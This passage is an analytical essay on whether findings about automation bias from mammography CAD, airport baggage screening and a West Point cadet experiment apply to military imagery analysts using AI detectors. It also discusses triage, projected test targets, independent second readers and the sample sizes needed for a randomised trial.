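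Similar errors occur outside image search. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. The paper also cites a review that found automation bias in people with only one task to do, so an analyst who can concentrate on the imagery may still be prone to it.

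Mammography and baggage screening are a small sample, and their results do not match exactly. Mammogram readers did much worse on unmarked cancers, while screeners in one experiment found at least three in five of the unmarked bombs. Much of the evidence also comes from volunteers or from test sets with unusually many targets. Military analysts are likely to err in the same directions, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

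### Why they might not

Training and rules could change even the direction of the errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two American air defence systems with very similar automatic functions. The Army told crews of one system, Patriot, to use the automatic mode by default and trained them with rote drills. In 2003, Patriot units in Iraq mistook two coalition aircraft for enemies, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had confirmed the system's wrong identification.

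The Navy trained the crews of its AEGIS system to rely on their own judgement. In 1988 the AEGIS system on the USS Vincennes correctly showed an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. The Army's crews had trusted the machine too much, while the Navy's crew trusted it too little. CSET's explanation is plausible, but these accidents were chosen because they were disasters, so they cannot show how often crews made either error or whether training caused it.

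In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) instead attributes both accidents to flaws in how the armed forces acquire and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system lost precision after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave the patch low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without a restart. If Ding is right, teaching crews about automation bias would not address an important cause of the accidents. Laboratory experiments would also miss this cause, because they do not examine how the software was acquired or developed.

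Jovchevski and colleagues also define automation bias more narrowly than many writers on military AI do. They argue that an operator shows it only if contrary evidence was available and the operator had a reasonable chance to consider it. When commanders allow seconds for a decision that needs minutes, the fault lies in how they use the system. The distinction matters in practice because a better display can't help an analyst who has no time to look at it.

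The most direct evidence against simple transfer comes from an experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for a first answer, then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers compared them with 702 young people with some university education from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

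In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted figures were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, and so had more reason to take advice. The difference in switching remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice images give only a rough measure of skill.

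The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that military training does not reduce excessive distrust, but that figure almost certainly overstates the distrust. The cadets' analysis includes 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice counted (236 × 5 × 4/9). The 45% therefore seems to include many trials in which cadets already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

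Cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the researchers described its source as extensively tested (8.5% of trials compared with 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration. It would be on the job if such descriptions were accurate, but in the experiment the source described as tested was wrong just as often as the untested one. Cadets who trust such descriptions may also trust a manufacturer's exaggerated claims.

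The experiment is a good reason not to assume that soldiers will follow wrong advice as often as civilians do. It is weaker evidence about imagery analysts, because the cadets identified an aircraft already in front of them rather than searching for one. It also couldn't test what happens when a detector gives no alert. Experience does not always help in that case. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to overlook a problem that the automation had not reported.

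### CAD's average effect of zero

CAD's average result in mammography should not be used to predict the average effect of military software. It came from software that raised many false marks and often missed the same cancers as its readers. Newer AI has done better at the same task, and the Israeli radar analysts found more targets when the marks were good and fewer when they were poor. The effect of military software will depend on which of these systems it resembles.

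The reasons for CAD's failure do carry over. Suppose the Pentagon's figures from 2024 were hit rates for the same targets, so that analysts found 84 of every 100 and the software found 60. If the two missed targets independently, the software would find about ten of the 16 that analysts missed. If camouflage and cloud hid targets from both, and the software found only 30% of those 16, it would find about five. Analysts could cancel that gain by missing five of the 84 they would have found without the software.

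An armed force should therefore neither expect failure because CAD failed nor assume a benefit because the software finds many targets.

### Unmarked targets

The finding that people look less carefully at areas the machine has not marked is the most likely to carry over, at least in direction. Analysts have even more reason than radiologists to rely on marks, because nobody can closely examine every field and car park in wide-area imagery. Unlike a tumour, which is hard to see only by accident, an enemy army can learn what a detector overlooks and hide its most valuable equipment accordingly. If it does, the absence of a mark is weakest as evidence for the targets that matter most.

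The loss could be trivial or severe, depending on how many targets the software misses. Among Taplin's radiologists, sensitivity fell by about 7 percentage points on the visible cancers that CAD left unmarked. If analysts lost as much on the targets their software missed, a 10% miss rate would be offset by a gain in sensitivity of less than one point on the remaining targets. The gain needed would be about 5 points at a 40% miss rate and about 16 at 70%, as in bad weather.

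These figures assume that analysts react in the same way in all conditions when the detector flags nothing. They might react differently if someone tells them when the detector is unreliable. The Israeli analysts adjusted to the reliability figures they received, so a warning tied to the weather or terrain is worth testing. General warnings did little for mammogram readers, but a specific warning such as "this detector misses most vehicles under cloud" is more useful than "AI can make mistakes".

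### False alarms and miscues

Analysts will probably dismiss some true alarms when most alarms are false. Rare targets lower the PPV in any job, and baggage screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on explosives they could not recognise. How often analysts do the same will depend on what else they can check. An analyst with a recent image or an intercepted message may have good grounds to reject a mark that a screener could only guess about. Pressure to find something could instead lead analysts to accept false alarms.

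Airports' best remedy, sending every bag that triggers an alarm to secondary search, carries over only in part. It works because a search does little harm. The military equivalent is to have every alarm prompt another image or a second analyst's opinion, which could work well if there are enough satellites, drones and people. If an alarm led directly to an attack, the analyst could not dismiss it, and a false alarm could kill someone.

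The evidence on miscues is thinner and comes mainly from one airport experiment and a few with mammograms. After the software marks a decoy, an analyst could plausibly overlook a real launcher under nearby trees, even if they recognised the decoy as false.

But the effect could also be smaller than at airports. A screener can stop a bag after finding one weapon, while an analyst often has to report every vehicle at a site and so has a reason to keep searching. No experiment on miscues tested people who were told to report every target, so a smaller effect is only a reasonable guess, and the size of any difference is unknown.

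### Triage

Triage should help most with imagery that nobody would otherwise examine. In the Missouri study of missile sites, software searched about 90,000 square kilometres in an average of 42 minutes, according to SpaceNews. That was more than 80 times as efficient as a human visual search, which implies that people would need at least 56 hours to search the same area. Both the software and the analysts located 90% of the sites. Missile sites are large and do not change much, so the result is weak evidence about single vehicles, but it strongly supports letting software choose where analysts look first.

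The gains in the Swedish MASAI trial may not carry over, because they depended on a score that reliably placed most cancers in the top tenth of mammograms. The researchers could set that scale in advance because women and X-ray machines change slowly. A military score may become unreliable when the enemy moves to different terrain or repaints its vehicles. Swedish doctors also diagnosed the cancers that screening had missed, so the researchers could check that triage was safe. If analysts stop looking at low-scoring images, nobody may ever find out what they missed.

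Random checks could replace part of that missing feedback. An air force could send a random sample of low-scoring images to analysts, without the scores, and count the targets they find. The sample would have to be large. If one low-scoring image in 1,100 held a target, roughly the rate implied for cancers in MASAI, analysts would have to read about 11,000 images to come across ten targets. The checks would also miss targets that neither the software nor the analysts can detect.

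### Projected targets for analysts

Threat image projection is another way to supply feedback. An air force could insert stored images of vehicles into the imagery its analysts search and record which ones they find. It could also show the detector's marks on a random half of the inserted vehicles, which would directly measure how many more analysts miss when there is no mark.

The statistics of reliability carry over unchanged, but the number of targets needed to compare analysts does not, because it depends on how much they differ in skill. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected items per screener were enough for a rough comparison. If 2.9% of images contained a projected item, as at the airport, and each image took two minutes, an analyst would need about 115 hours to see 100 items. This is practical for a unit that searches imagery every day.

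The scores would still have to be checked against the detection of real targets. The airport did this with covert tests, and an air force could do something similar by hiding its own vehicles in a training area and photographing them without telling the analysts. Inserted vehicles would also need correct shadows, tracks and, in radar images, reflections, or analysts might learn to spot the editing. As at airports, the scores would be incomplete without a count of false alarms.

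The greatest danger is that an inserted target enters a real report. At an airport, the system removes the artificial bomb at once, and if that fails, staff search a harmless bag. A military detection can go much further before anyone corrects it. Defense One describes how planners turn a target database into a war plan, which other staff use to write orders for aircraft. An inserted launcher that stayed in the database could lead to an attack on whatever was at that location. Confusing software makes such accidents more likely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita mention the false alert of a ballistic missile attack on Hawaii, which they attribute to menus without clear distinctions.

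The safest way to test analysts with inserted targets would be to use archived images on a separate system with no connection to live reporting. However, analysts would know they were being tested and might search more carefully than usual. A compromise is to mix archived images into the normal queue and have the software block any report on them until it has revealed and deleted the inserted target. Even then, analysts could tell a colleague about a fake launcher before the software reveals it, or they might hesitate over a real one because they suspect a test. For imagery that supports an operation in progress, those risks outweigh the value of measuring performance more accurately.

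### Second analysts

Double reading with arbitration improved detection and recall rates in mammography, and it should suit difficult military images too. The second analyst must work without seeing the first analyst's answer or the software's marks. Otherwise all three may repeat the same error, and their agreement will be mistaken for confirmation.

At Minab, more reviewers with the same outdated records would probably have made the same mistake, and new information would have helped more. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying the site was a school, and that some targeting experts propose automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such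 software could be a valuable second reader if it compares targets with independent, current sources, but it would add very little if it only checks the same database again.

### How large would a trial have to be?

Without random assignment, it is hard to tell what a detector has changed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Shabibi's figures from the monitoring group Airwars. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven's introduction in Somalia, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the following two years. But the US government had relaxed its rules for strikes there shortly before, so the comparison has the same weakness as the before-and-after studies of CAD. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used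 AI.

A trial could avoid this problem by randomly assigning analysts' shifts to work with or without marks. Whole shifts are better than single images, because an analyst who expects marks may search differently even when none appear. The number of targets needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. To tell 85% from 80%, n is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 confirmed targets in each group.

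Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 mammograms from five registries, with 3,159 cancers among them. If cancer was equally common with and without CAD, only about 650 of those cancers were in the group read without it. Because the groups were so unequal, the study had about the same power as one with 1,000 cancers in each group. If one military image in 200 contained a target, a trial would need 360,000 images to include about 1,800 targets. At two minutes per image, twenty analysts would need about 15 weeks to read them.

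Showing every target to the same analysts twice, with and without marks, reduces the number of targets needed only if their answers are fairly stable. About 470 targets would be enough if the two answers differed on 15% of them, but it would take almost 880 if they differed on 28%, as readers' decisions did in the British trial of CAD. Twenty analysts who each judged the same 45 targets would provide 900 answers, but they would not replace 900 different targets, because the result might depend on a few unusual vehicles.

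A test set with more targets would be quicker to read, but at least part of the trial should use a realistic rate, because rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of targets. The trial also needs enough civilian vehicles that resemble the targets. The formula gives the same sample size for false alarms, so the trial would need about 900 lookalikes in each group to detect whether the software had raised the share that analysts mistake for enemy vehicles from 15% to 20%.
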